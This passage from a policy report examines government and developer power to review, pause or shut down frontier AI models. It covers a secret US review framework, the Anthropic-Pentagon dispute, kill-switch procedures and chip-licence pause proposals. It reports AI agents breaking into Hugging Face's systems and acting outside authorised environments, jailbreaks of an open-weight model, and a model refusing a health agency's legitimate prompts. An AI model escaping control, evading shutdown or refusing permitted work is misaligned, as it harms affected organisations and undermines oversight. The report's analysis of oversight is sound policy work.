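The order required a finished framework by 1 August, and an official told CBS News that it was ready (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had still not seen the details on the morning of 4 August, when the White House was due to brief them. The administration did not publish the framework.

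CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that participation is voluntary, and that neither the government nor a developer has to publish the results of a review or even reveal that one took place. Altman did disclose that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model, and called the process "productive". Because the terms are secret, neither outsiders nor developers that were not at the briefing can tell what a company would risk by declining. Those developers have to decide whether to join without knowing what joining involves.

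Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* cites Politico's sources as saying that the reviews would cover only US developers' top products. In October, Conner was still asking which models the review process covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The second question matters to Britain, whose AI Security Institute also tests new models under voluntary arrangements.

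### The September accord

On 29 September Trump and the heads or senior executives of six companies signed a one-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Each company promises to monitor its models during training and deployment, to have an internal team and an outside auditor check that the monitoring works, and to have an independent committee of its board oversee the results.

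None of this gives the government a say over a release. The accord has no penalties and does not settle who picks the auditors or what standards they apply, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out. Trump called it "morally binding". The accord seems the safest of these steps to refuse. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, and nobody has reported that either company suffered for it.

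The accord could become firmer. Its text leaves open that its measures might one day become law, and on 3 December officials agreed on deadlines with the six companies. Each company is to form its internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force has commissioned a report on AI risks that will cover "model control and accountability".

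### Fear of a shutdown, or alarm about hacking?

Officials had a reason to look closely at GPT-5.6 that was unrelated to Anthropic's shutdown. A source told Axios that the government intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI's own results give some support to that comparison. On ExploitBench, a test of the ability to exploit software flaws, GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview while producing about a third as much output. OpenAI added that the model was better at finding and fixing flaws than at reliably carrying out complete attacks. The company had also been working with the administration on the release since before Fable 5 went offline.

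The request to OpenAI also weakens the theory that officials had simply been punishing Anthropic. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, took the request to show that Anthropic was not a special case.

But alarm about hacking mainly explains why officials asked, not why developers agreed. Anthropic's compliance in April shows that a developer could give way without the pressure of a shutdown, although it gave up fairly little. It had already decided that Mythos was too dangerous to release to the public, and the dispute was over access for about 70 more organisations. OpenAI, by contrast, gave up a public launch. Altman wrote that the company had planned "open access" until the government asked for a preview.

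The formula from earlier in the report gives a rough estimate of whether fear of a shutdown could have been enough to make OpenAI accept the delay. Altman hoped for a general release after a couple of weeks. Suppose each day of that delay cost OpenAI as much as a day of full shutdown would have. Waiting 14 days to avoid an 18-day shutdown was then worthwhile only if the chance of a shutdown was at least 78% (14 ÷ 18). On 24 June, however, nobody outside the talks knew when Fable 5 would return. If OpenAI feared a 60-day shutdown, a 23% chance was enough. The preview also brought in some revenue, which lowers both figures. So the threat alone could have been enough, but only if OpenAI thought a shutdown was fairly likely or expected it to be long.

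OpenAI's stated reason was that a short preview was "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks". This implies that it expected a refusal to slow the release, though it may also have wanted goodwill while officials were still writing the framework. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls it "certain" that OpenAI took note of what had happened to Anthropic. OpenAI surely did, but that doesn't show that it acted because of the threat. Officials probably made the June request because of the hacking ability, and the shutdown probably made the request harder to refuse. The best test would be a developer that turned down a similar request after June, but no such case is public.

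The effect may also build up over time. Hoefer (2026) argued in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that individual enforcement decisions become precedents, and that enough of them start to work like a rule before anyone has written one.

### What developers still decide

During the GPT-5.6 preview, OpenAI still made most of the decisions about its product. It designed three versions, built their safeguards and set their prices, charging $30 per million tokens (short pieces of text) that Sol produces. It also announced plans to offer Sol on another company's chips in July. The June order does not dictate what developers train or stop their own staff from using a model that is waiting for release. Design is the least secure of these freedoms, since Anthropic had to change Fable 5's safeguards before its restart. The accord does cover training, but the companies monitor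 themselves in that area.

The commentator Andrew Curran objected to people who saw the GPT-5.6 delay as a win for safety. In a post quoted in thezvi's *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*, he argued that slower releases do not slow training, so the gap between the models inside the laboratories and the ones the public can use "will steadily widen".

The first half of this is right, but the second needs a qualification, which thezvi partly supplies. If every release waits two months, the public stays two months behind where it would otherwise be, and the lag grows only if the reviews get longer. But if models improve faster each year, a two-month lag will mean a larger gap in ability. Reviews could also slow training indirectly by reducing the revenue that funds it.

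A wider gap between a laboratory's internal models and its released ones matters because some dangers arise before release. Holding back a launch would not have stopped the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems. A wider gap also gives a laboratory's staff, and perhaps the officials who review its models, access to capabilities that nobody else can use or examine.

Foreign developers don't face this delay. In June thezvi estimated that Chinese models were about nine months behind, which would leave a comfortable lead after a two-month review. That estimate soon looked optimistic, because on 17 July the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, which CNBC reported had largely caught up with Fable and GPT-5.6. David Sacks wrote, "This is how you lose the AI race."

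### The case for review before release

A model that can find unknown flaws in banking or hospital software helps whoever gets it first. If defenders have it for a month before the public does, they can repair some of those flaws before attackers start looking. Kent Walker of Google welcomed the June order for this reason. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that early access gives agencies time to probe a model for offensive and defensive uses. It warns that a voluntary process may leave gaps if major developers decline to take part or the review is too short.

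Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for AI safety, thinks voluntary review is too weak. He told TAG24 that the government must be able to block systems that pose "an unacceptable national security risk". Without that power, a developer could release a model even after a review found a serious danger.

Review before release also avoids much of the disruption of a later shutdown, because no customer depends on the model yet. But officials risk little and attract few complaints by holding back a model that nobody uses, so a threat to do so is more credible than a threat to switch off a popular product. This gives officials more leverage before a launch than after it, including leverage to seek unrelated favours.

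### Secrecy and favouritism

On 9 September, 28 organisations asked Trump to publish the framework. They ranged from the free-market Americans for Prosperity to Public Citizen, a consumer group on the left. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they accepted that some details might have to stay secret, but asked to see the standards, requirements and structure. Hale (2026) reported in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* that federal agencies had also been sued by then over the lack of disclosure.

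Keeping the questions on a hacking test secret is reasonable, since developers could otherwise train their models to pass it and attackers could learn from it. Hiding the definition of a covered model or the criteria for a decision is much harder to justify. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* draws the same distinction. The Semafor commentary on the framework's secrecy is more relaxed, suggesting that the government has no real method of certifying safety to conceal and mostly wants advance notice of what is coming. If so, developers are worse off than they would be with a secret test, because there is no standard for them to meet.

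Secrecy also favors the companies that officials choose to brief. The coalition worried that a framework known only to the largest laboratories would entrench them. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that developers of open-source models had largely missed the preview. The advantage matters less while the reviews cover only the most capable models, which few small companies can build, but a small company may not know whether its next model will be reviewed.

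Choosing the early users is a more direct way to favour someone. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, describes a hypothetical administration that gives the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election and denies it to the Democrats. There is no public evidence of anything like this. The dispute over Mythos is a less dramatic example. The European Union had been pressing Anthropic to give some important European companies access, thezvi wrote in May, and the White House's refusal kept them out. Officials may have had security reasons, but they were also deciding whose systems got protection first.

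Some officials had other business with the same developers. Before the shutdown, Bessent and Lutnick had discussed how the government might take ownership stakes in large AI companies, Semafor reported. Bessent's department helped lead the work on the framework, and Lutnick controlled the export restrictions. The talks were at an early stage, and nobody has shown that either man linked them to a release. But because the criteria are private, it would be hard for anyone to rule that out.

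### Is this a licensing system?

Conner argues in an article for the Center for American Progress that the steps since April amount to licensing in practice, because officials set the standards, choose the early users and decide when the public gets a model. The White House replies that everything is voluntary. If both sides mean an ordinary licence, they have the wrong comparison. An ordinary licence comes with a law that forbids acting without one, an application to an identified agency and some way to challenge a refusal. American developers have had none of these protections and have no general legal duty to apply.

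The government informally approved the release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI wanted to launch to everyone, waited at the government's request, and launched after officials agreed. The Mythos lists are evidence that the government also had a say in who could use that model. This is closer to standing control because it continued from April into the summer. The evidence for later models is weaker. OpenAI submitted Astra for review, but the public doesn't know whether officials asked for changes or could have delayed it.

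Conner does not want the government to give up the power altogether, and accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily. But Conner objects to a president doing so alone, under rules that Congress did not write and the public cannot read.

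## When the developer holds the switch

Developers could switch off their own models long before any official tried to. If the power to stop a model brings control, developers already have it over everyone who relies on their hosted models, including governments. The Pentagon accused Anthropic of something close to this in early 2026, and the lawsuits that followed produced unusually good evidence of what a developer can do to a customer already running its model.

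### The dispute with the Pentagon

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Claude Gov's own usage policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and kill targets without human control. In autumn 2025, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare.

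Anthropic considered Claude too unreliable for autonomous weapons, and argued that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI can do with data about Americans. The Pentagon held that the military, not a supplier, decides which uses are safe. On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because the first treated Anthropic as a danger to the military and the second treated it as essential. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

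Sources date the label to February or March because Hegseth imposed it in stages. He announced it on X on 27 February, about an hour after Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. The formal determination is dated 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. Hegseth also told every company that does business with the military to end all commercial dealings with Anthropic. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed this. The Pentagon itself kept Claude for a transition of up to six months.

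### No switch on classified systems

Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who was negotiating the contract, also wrote the risk assessment behind the label, although Pentagon rules assign that job to the under secretary for intelligence. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. If he was right, Anthropic had the same kind of leverage over the Pentagon that Lutnick would have over Anthropic in June.

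Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed on 22 April, says that once Claude is running in classified Pentagon systems, the company cannot reach the model, see how anyone uses it, or disable or alter it. Axios' *Anthropic* summed this up as having no "kill switch". Anthropic hands the model to the Pentagon or a contractor, and the model does not change after that. To alter it, Anthropic would have to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers would test before using. Since others run the servers, they can presumably shut the model off.

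A company's brief is partisan, but the government offered no evidence against this account and gradually stopped disputing it. In a declaration of 17 March, Michael warned that Anthropic could shut off access. In another a week later, he discussed only the risk from model updates. Government lawyers eventually told the court that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern" and argued instead that Anthropic might deliver a future version with hidden changes.

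None of this helps a bank or hospital that uses Claude as a hosted model. Some government users were in a similar position. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts even though nobody had switched anything off or meant to obstruct the agency. The refusals continued until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

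### Control without a switch

The usage policy bound the Pentagon only by contract. Anthropic could not enforce it by technical means or directly see whether the Pentagon was obeying it. If Anthropic had discovered a violation, it could have sued or declined to supply the next model. This arrangement was weak, but it gave Anthropic standing control over two kinds of use without any power to stop the model.

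Michael described a stronger form of control, saying that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders expected the Pentagon to call them in real time whenever it wanted an exception to one of the two prohibitions. Such calls would have given the company a part in live military decisions, though only about uses the contract otherwise ruled out. Anthropic denies ever seeking an approval role. Amodei has said that the two exceptions concern "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making", according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*.

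A developer can also train a model to refuse certain tasks. For a soldier who needs one of those tasks done, a refusal is as bad as a switched-off model. But refusals give the developer much less leverage than a switch does, because the buyer can look for them in testing and the developer cannot add new ones to a model it can no longer reach. To extract new concessions, a supplier needs something it can still change or withhold once the customer depends on it.

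| Means of control | Claude in classified systems | Claude for an ordinary business customer |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off access | No | Yes |
| Usage terms | Yes, but Anthropic cannot monitor or enforce them | Yes, and Anthropic can detect and sometimes block violations |
| Limits from training | Yes, and they stay the same until a new model arrives | Yes, and they can change with each new version |
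| Withholding the next model | Yes | Yes |

### Why two courts disagreed

Hegseth had acted under two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge those actions in different courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. Several agencies had ordered their staff to stop using Claude within hours of Trump's post, so the March injunction came too late to prevent some of the damage.

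Lin held that section 3252 of Title 10 concerns covert sabotage or subversion by an adversary, not open refusal of a contract term. She also found that the government had denied Anthropic a fair process and punished it for criticising the Pentagon in public. She cited a 4 March email from Michael to Amodei as evidence that the security concern was a pretext. Michael wrote that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, two days after his memorandum had called Anthropic an unacceptable threat.

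The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., reached the opposite result under the other statute, section 4713 of Title 41, which covers the risk that any person may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The court had refused in April to suspend the label during a military conflict, and on 25 September it upheld the label by two votes to one. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), the majority held that training Claude to refuse tasks is manipulation, whatever the motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" has to be read alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously", because otherwise the government could label any contractor that enforces a lawful restriction officials dislike.

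The rulings are compatible on the statutes. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower law, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). But the judges disagreed about why the Pentagon acted. Lin found retaliation for speech, while the majority found a contract dispute and noted that the Pentagon had worked with Anthropic through years of its advocacy on AI safety. Both motives were probably present. Hegseth's ultimatum supports the majority's account, because he tied the label to the contract clause two days before Amodei's public refusal. But the dispute was already in the press when he did so, and a ban on unrelated business with Anthropic did nothing to help the Pentagon buy better software.

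The National Law Review article warns that, under the majority's reading, an ordinary software company might count as a supply-chain risk simply because it can cut off a customer that doesn't pay. If so, the kind of switch that Lieu's bill would require developers to maintain might disqualify them from defence work.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, defended the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). He argued that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses. That is a good reason to choose another supplier, as Anthropic accepted, but a weaker reason to treat the company as a possible saboteur. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

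Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. The petition was still pending two days later, and in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the court to grant it. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can remove Claude and stop contractors from using it in defence work, but other federal agencies may still use it.

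Whatever the full court decides, the Pentagon had more power in this dispute than Anthropic. Anthropic's refusal meant the Pentagon needed a replacement within six months. Anthropic estimated that the government's response could have cost it several billion dollars of 2026 revenue if the courts had let the whole response stand. The appeals court was sceptical about the harm because Anthropic's valuation had risen above $900 billion, but more than a hundred worried business customers had contacted the company.

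### How developers stop their own models

A switch is of little use to a developer that doesn't notice when to use it. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) complained that OpenAI had apparently failed to detect and disrupt the attack as it happened. In August, lawmakers led by Representatives Greg Casar and Doris Matsui had to ask the company when it had fully stopped the agent (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026).

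OpenAI's reply described work on "automated shutdown capabilities", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI developing automated shutdown capabilities for AI systems*. Casar (2026) dates the reply to 31 August, while press reports date it to 2 September. The Next Web (2026) reported that the company had already published this plan. OpenAI is building monitoring with graduated responses and eventually wants software to shut models down automatically when a problem is severe.

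For now, people decide whether to stop an agent. The consultant Alex Goryachev (2026) describes the current procedure in *The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes*. An automated alert goes to researchers and security engineers, who have 30 minutes to check whether it is genuine. Goryachev points out that the 30 minutes are for verifying the alert, and that OpenAI has not published how long it takes to stop an agent after an alert. An agent can do a lot in half an hour, and the check could be the slowest part of an emergency stop.

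The check exists because false alarms are expensive. Suppose, with invented figures, that a false stop wastes $100,000 of work and that another half hour of a real escape does $10 million of damage. If p is the chance that an alert is genuine, stopping immediately is cheaper when p × $10 million exceeds (1 − p) × $100,000, which means when p is above about 1%. But the developer bears the cost of its own false stops, while others may bear much of the damage from an escape, as Hugging Face did. A developer that counts only a tenth of the damage will wait until p reaches about 9%. Automating the stop would make it faster but wouldn't change this incentive, because the developer would still choose the threshold.

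Outsiders can't easily tell how well these procedures work. OpenAI did not give the lawmakers the logs of the attack, and Casar called its answer insufficient. He made the same complaint to Anthropic, which had not said how many times in the past year a model in internal use had acted outside its authorised environment. Some secrecy is reasonable, since attackers may learn from logs which weaknesses to look for, but that doesn't explain withholding a count of incidents.

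### Anthropic's voluntary pause

A developer can also hold back a model when nothing has gone wrong with it. Kahn (2026) reported on 1 September that Anthropic had temporarily paused some of its training. On 30 November, Amodei announced a larger step in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from a very large amount of text. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that the company would use the time to improve security and alignment, meaning how reliably its models act as people intend. Smaller-scale research continues.

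Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into greater capabilities. Its existing models stay on sale, so it is giving up future rather than present revenue.

The delay will probably do little to slow the field. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or at most half a day for each week Anthropic waits. Likely reasons are that Anthropic continues its research and its competitors continue their work. The forecast covers only the training delay, so it doesn't measure the benefits of better security or how much misuse the pause in releases may prevent. The small effect suggests why Clark wanted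 a brake that several companies would use together.

### Who checks the developer?

Developers who decide for themselves can refuse a government. Anthropic risked billions of dollars to keep two restrictions, and it thought the law had failed to address at least one of the restricted uses. But the protection this offers depends on other developers refusing too. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. One company's refusal may therefore do more to keep its own product out of a surveillance programme than to prevent the programme.

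Money also influences these decisions. Anthropic gave up most of its original restrictions under pressure from the Pentagon, and it was preparing to sell shares when Amodei let the government's June deadline for withdrawing Fable 5 pass. Kennedy's Emergency Button Act would leave such decisions with the same people. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, reported in September that OpenAI itself wanted Congress to require independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluations before release.

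Customers have less protection from a developer than the developer has from the government. When Hegseth went too far, Anthropic could rely on the First Amendment and on the laws that govern federal agencies. Neither normally stops a private company from closing an account. The customer has its contract, but the developer usually wrote it, and a court may take months to enforce it. Most of the conditions that gave Lutnick leverage over Anthropic can hold here too. Losing access may ruin a small business while barely hurting the developer, and the customer needs the developer's consent to get back in.

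A customer's best defence is usually another model. In the earlier formula, the developer's loss depended on how many days its model stayed off. A customer's loss depends on that number or the number of days it needs to switch suppliers, whichever is smaller. After the Pentagon's label, one of Anthropic's partners replaced Claude with a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. The Pentagon allowed itself 180 days to switch. Foreign customers also worry that Washington could order the cut-off, in which case a second American supplier might not help. For other customers, a tested fallback removes much of the developer's leverage, whatever its contract allows.

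## Where a shutdown order does not reach, and shutdown built into chips

A bank in Frankfurt that fears an American shutdown order can download an open-weight model and run it on its own servers, where only the bank can switch it off. A criminal can do the same. Lutnick's order to Anthropic worked because one company held the weights and had to obey American law. Such an order is much less effective when either condition is missing.

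### Published weights

Maldonado, in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, points out that no order can recall weights once a developer has published them, so any testing has to happen before release. In August 2026 the Chinese developer Z.ai held back the weights of its GLM-5.3 model for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability. Z.ai gave selected security partners early access while it strengthened the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

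Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated attacks. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. Better safeguards might not have helped for long anyway, because anyone who holds a model's weights can alter it. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reported that Britain's AI Security Institute calls this "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". In June officials could insist that Anthropic repair Fable 5's filters before anyone used the model again, but nobody can insist on that for every copy of GLM-5.3.

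### How much time a stop buys

A shutdown keeps an ability scarce only until someone publishes a model that has it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures that delay by taking an open-weight model's score on a broad index and finding the first day a closed model on public sale matched it. On 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China's Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, level with Fable 5 at launch. So less than six months after the government took Fable 5 offline, anyone can download a model that scores as well, published by Amazon, whose researchers reported the jailbreak.

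A broad score is a poor guide to hacking ability, where the gap between open and closed models is wider. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gave that estimate for GLM-5.3. In July the AI Security Institute had estimated four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. But CAISI matched that summer's leading open model, GLM-5.2, to a closed model about four months older in hacking and about six months older overall. The gap may now be growing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in November that it could reach nine months, because Chinese laboratories are finding it harder to rent advanced chips and distil American models. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

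A few months can still be valuable. In September, five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Fasano and colleagues judged that comparable models had arrived. In between, the members of Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 flaws in important software.

A short lead also puts pressure on the developer. If rivals will give away an equally good model in 93 days, an 18-day shutdown uses up nearly a fifth of the time the developer has to sell a better one. Open-weight competition may therefore make the developer more willing to settle, even though it makes a shutdown less useful for security.

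### Foreign developers

The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to act, but it cannot order Moonshot to switch off Kimi. Maldonado suggests that foreign models may require sanctions instead, and Bessent has raised the possibility of sanctions over distillation, according to the Trivium China Podcast's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments*. Sanctions might stop American companies from using a Chinese model, but copies of it would still work.

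Beijing could also limit foreign access to Chinese models. According to the podcast, Chinese regulators reportedly talked in July with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (Z.ai's Chinese name) about limiting the transfer of weights abroad. China later proposed new export controls, which Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, read as a sign that Beijing can stop these transfers, though it has not done so. If it did, a buyer who had already downloaded a model would keep it but might not get the next one.

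Few countries can avoid both the American and Chinese governments. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* notes that many "sovereign" national models are built on American or Chinese ones, and that nearly all of them need Nvidia's chips.

### Inside the laboratory

Mint's *AI in the grip of state control?* observed that the June letter applied to foreign researchers inside American laboratories. But training was not among the restrictions that Chris McGuire, a former White House official, listed in ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*. American staff could have kept using Fable 5, and Anthropic could have kept training its successor. By Raschka's dates, the stronger Fable 5.1 was on sale on 1 September, two months after Fable 5 returned.

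Such an order cuts a developer's income but does not stop its research, so it does little about dangers that begin before release, such as the Hugging Face breach.

### Did foreign customers leave?

European politicians reacted to the June shutdown within hours. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a country that depends on someone else's technology can be disconnected overnight, according to Euronews' *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models* (2026). The British MP Al Carns complained that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been trying out Fable 5 before the shutdown. Geert Wilders, the Dutch far-right leader, wanted Fable 5 back and urged the Netherlands to speed up work on its own models. At the G7 summit days later, President Macron told Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI that such an off switch would also hurt American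 AI companies. The leaders discussed a "trusted partners" arrangement to restore access, according to Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème* (2026).

The immediate damage was small. IO+'s *Are we really going to miss Mythos and Fable?* (2026) argued that no European company was likely to have built its business on models a few days old.

Large companies had also begun to protect themselves before the shutdown. Executives from Siemens, Renault, Orange and the French software company ChapsVision said they already used a mix of American, Chinese and European models, according to Zawya's *US curbs on AI spur European firms to spread the risk*, a Reuters report. Orange said the shutdown had made clear that Europe needs AI that "will never be switched off on a whim". But a researcher quoted in Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist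 AI sovereignty* thought most European businesses still put performance and productivity ahead of independence.

The best public evidence on switching comes from OpenRouter, a service that lets developers send work to hundreds of competing models. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026) used OpenRouter's data to argue that Z.ai took Anthropic's customers during the shutdown. Anthropic's share of traffic fell from 20.7% in the week it launched Fable 5 to 17.6% in the last full week of June, while Z.ai's rose from zero to 6.7%.

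Those figures overstate the effect. Anthropic's share was 19.1% before Fable 5 launched, so about half of the fall only reversed the gain that followed the launch. The article's daily figures show that an older Z.ai model was already handling about 63 billion tokens a day in early June, or nearly 2% of the total. Z.ai also released GLM-5.2 four days after the shutdown, at a tenth of Fable 5's price, which would have attracted customers anyway. The article quotes an analyst who expected "partial routing, not overnight replacement".

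Chinese models had been gaining for months by then. Their share of OpenRouter's traffic had been above 30% every week since 8 February, up from an average of 11% the year before, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter*. When Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* appeared in September, Chinese models had been ahead of American ones for 20 weeks in a row, starting about six weeks before the shutdown.

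Price explains much of this. Chinese open models cost 60% to 90% less, and the start-up Lindy moved all its work from Claude to DeepSeek to save millions of dollars. AI Central's *The Undercut* claims that American firms' use of Chinese models surged while Fable 5 was offline. Use may have surged then, but it kept growing after Fable 5 returned. By mid-July, two weeks after the return, Chinese models were processing a record 58% of American firms' tokens on the platform, according to Fortune (2026).

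Maldonado predicts that prudent buyers will now split their work between suppliers and hesitate to build critical systems on the most capable American models. That seems likely, but nobody has measured how much of this change the shutdown caused. OpenRouter also attracts developers who can switch easily, and a hospital or car maker may move much more slowly.

If buyers spread their work across several models, a shutdown will hurt them less. A shutdown will also push some of them towards models that American officials can neither repair nor stop, which gives those officials a reason to hesitate before ordering one. The developer may not benefit as much. Customers with a substitute ready can leave on the first day and stay away, and in the earlier formula that raises what a developer would concede to avoid a stop. Diversification therefore weakens Washington's power over foreign users more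 clearly than its power over Anthropic.

### Chips that need a licence to keep running

Even developers that no American order reaches need chips, and few companies can make the best ones. The campaign group PauseAI wants an international ban on building superintelligent AI. Its *Building the Pause Button* points out that only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and that Taiwan's TSMC produces roughly 90% of modern AI chips. A control built into the chips could stop a foreign developer's work or a training run inside a laboratory.

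One proposal is a licence that runs out. It would work roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer installs firmware, the basic software that operates a chip, with a counter and a way to recognise the licensing body's digital signature.
2. The chip's owner applies for a licence, and the licensing body decides whether to grant it.
3. The body uses a secret cryptographic key to sign a licence for a set number of processing cycles.
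4. The chip checks the signature and counts down as it works. In an offline version, it does not need a connection to the licensing body.
5. When the count reaches zero, the chip stops until its owner installs a new licence.

PauseAI estimated that developers could introduce such firmware "within a year". Its other idea, chips that destroy themselves when someone breaks preset conditions, is still at the research stage. Officials would also have to find the chips already in use and get their owners to install firmware that restricts them.

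Fable 5 ran until Lutnick acted. If it had instead depended on 30-day chip licences that he issued, he could have stopped it within a month by doing nothing. Legion would have had no order to challenge, only a pending application. Anthropic would also have needed his consent about twelve times a year, and he could have asked for something in return each time.

Whoever renews the licences therefore has ongoing control by design. An official with an emergency power may never use it, but a licensing body has to keep deciding who can use the chips. This helps in an emergency that nobody notices, because the system will eventually stop if nobody renews its permission. But it will also stop if the licensing office loses its key or a political dispute paralyses it, and hospitals may be using the same chips.

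### The Compute Pause Button

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a global "Compute Pause Button" that combines renewable licences with several other controls. It is meant to prevent the training of dangerously powerful models, whereas the June order withdrew models from customers.

The trigger would be the amount of computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs. Regulatory proposals often mention ceilings of 10²⁵ FLOP for a training run and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for a cluster of chips. Such a cluster running at full speed would reach the training ceiling in 10⁵ seconds, or about 28 hours. An inspector who read the records a month later would be too late to stop the run, so the plan includes hardware that could shut down a large cluster automatically.

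Hardware alone would not be enough. The plan also calls for a worldwide register of chips, identity checks on buyers, and limits on exports and production. Inspectors would audit the supply chain and the records of how owners used their chips.

Much of this system does not exist. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that some of the hardware controls are not ready to use, and they do not assume that governments are willing or able to run the system. They also expect any fixed ceiling to become outdated as developers learn to do more with less computation. If, for illustration, the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, the ceiling would have to fall from 10²⁵ FLOP to about 3 × 10²³ after five years to block a model of the same ability. An expert panel could lower the ceiling, but each reduction would bring more companies and universities under the system. It is also unclear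 which tests should guide the panel.

The plan would reach foreign developers only if their governments joined or the developers had no other source of chips. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* argues that either Washington or Beijing is unlikely to accept a pause without being able to confirm that the other is complying. It also notes that within a year of the United States tightening its chip controls, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making advanced chips for Huawei. DeepSeek is now adapting its software to Huawei's AI chips. A ceiling on training would not affect weights that people have already downloaded.

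### The danger of an enforced pause

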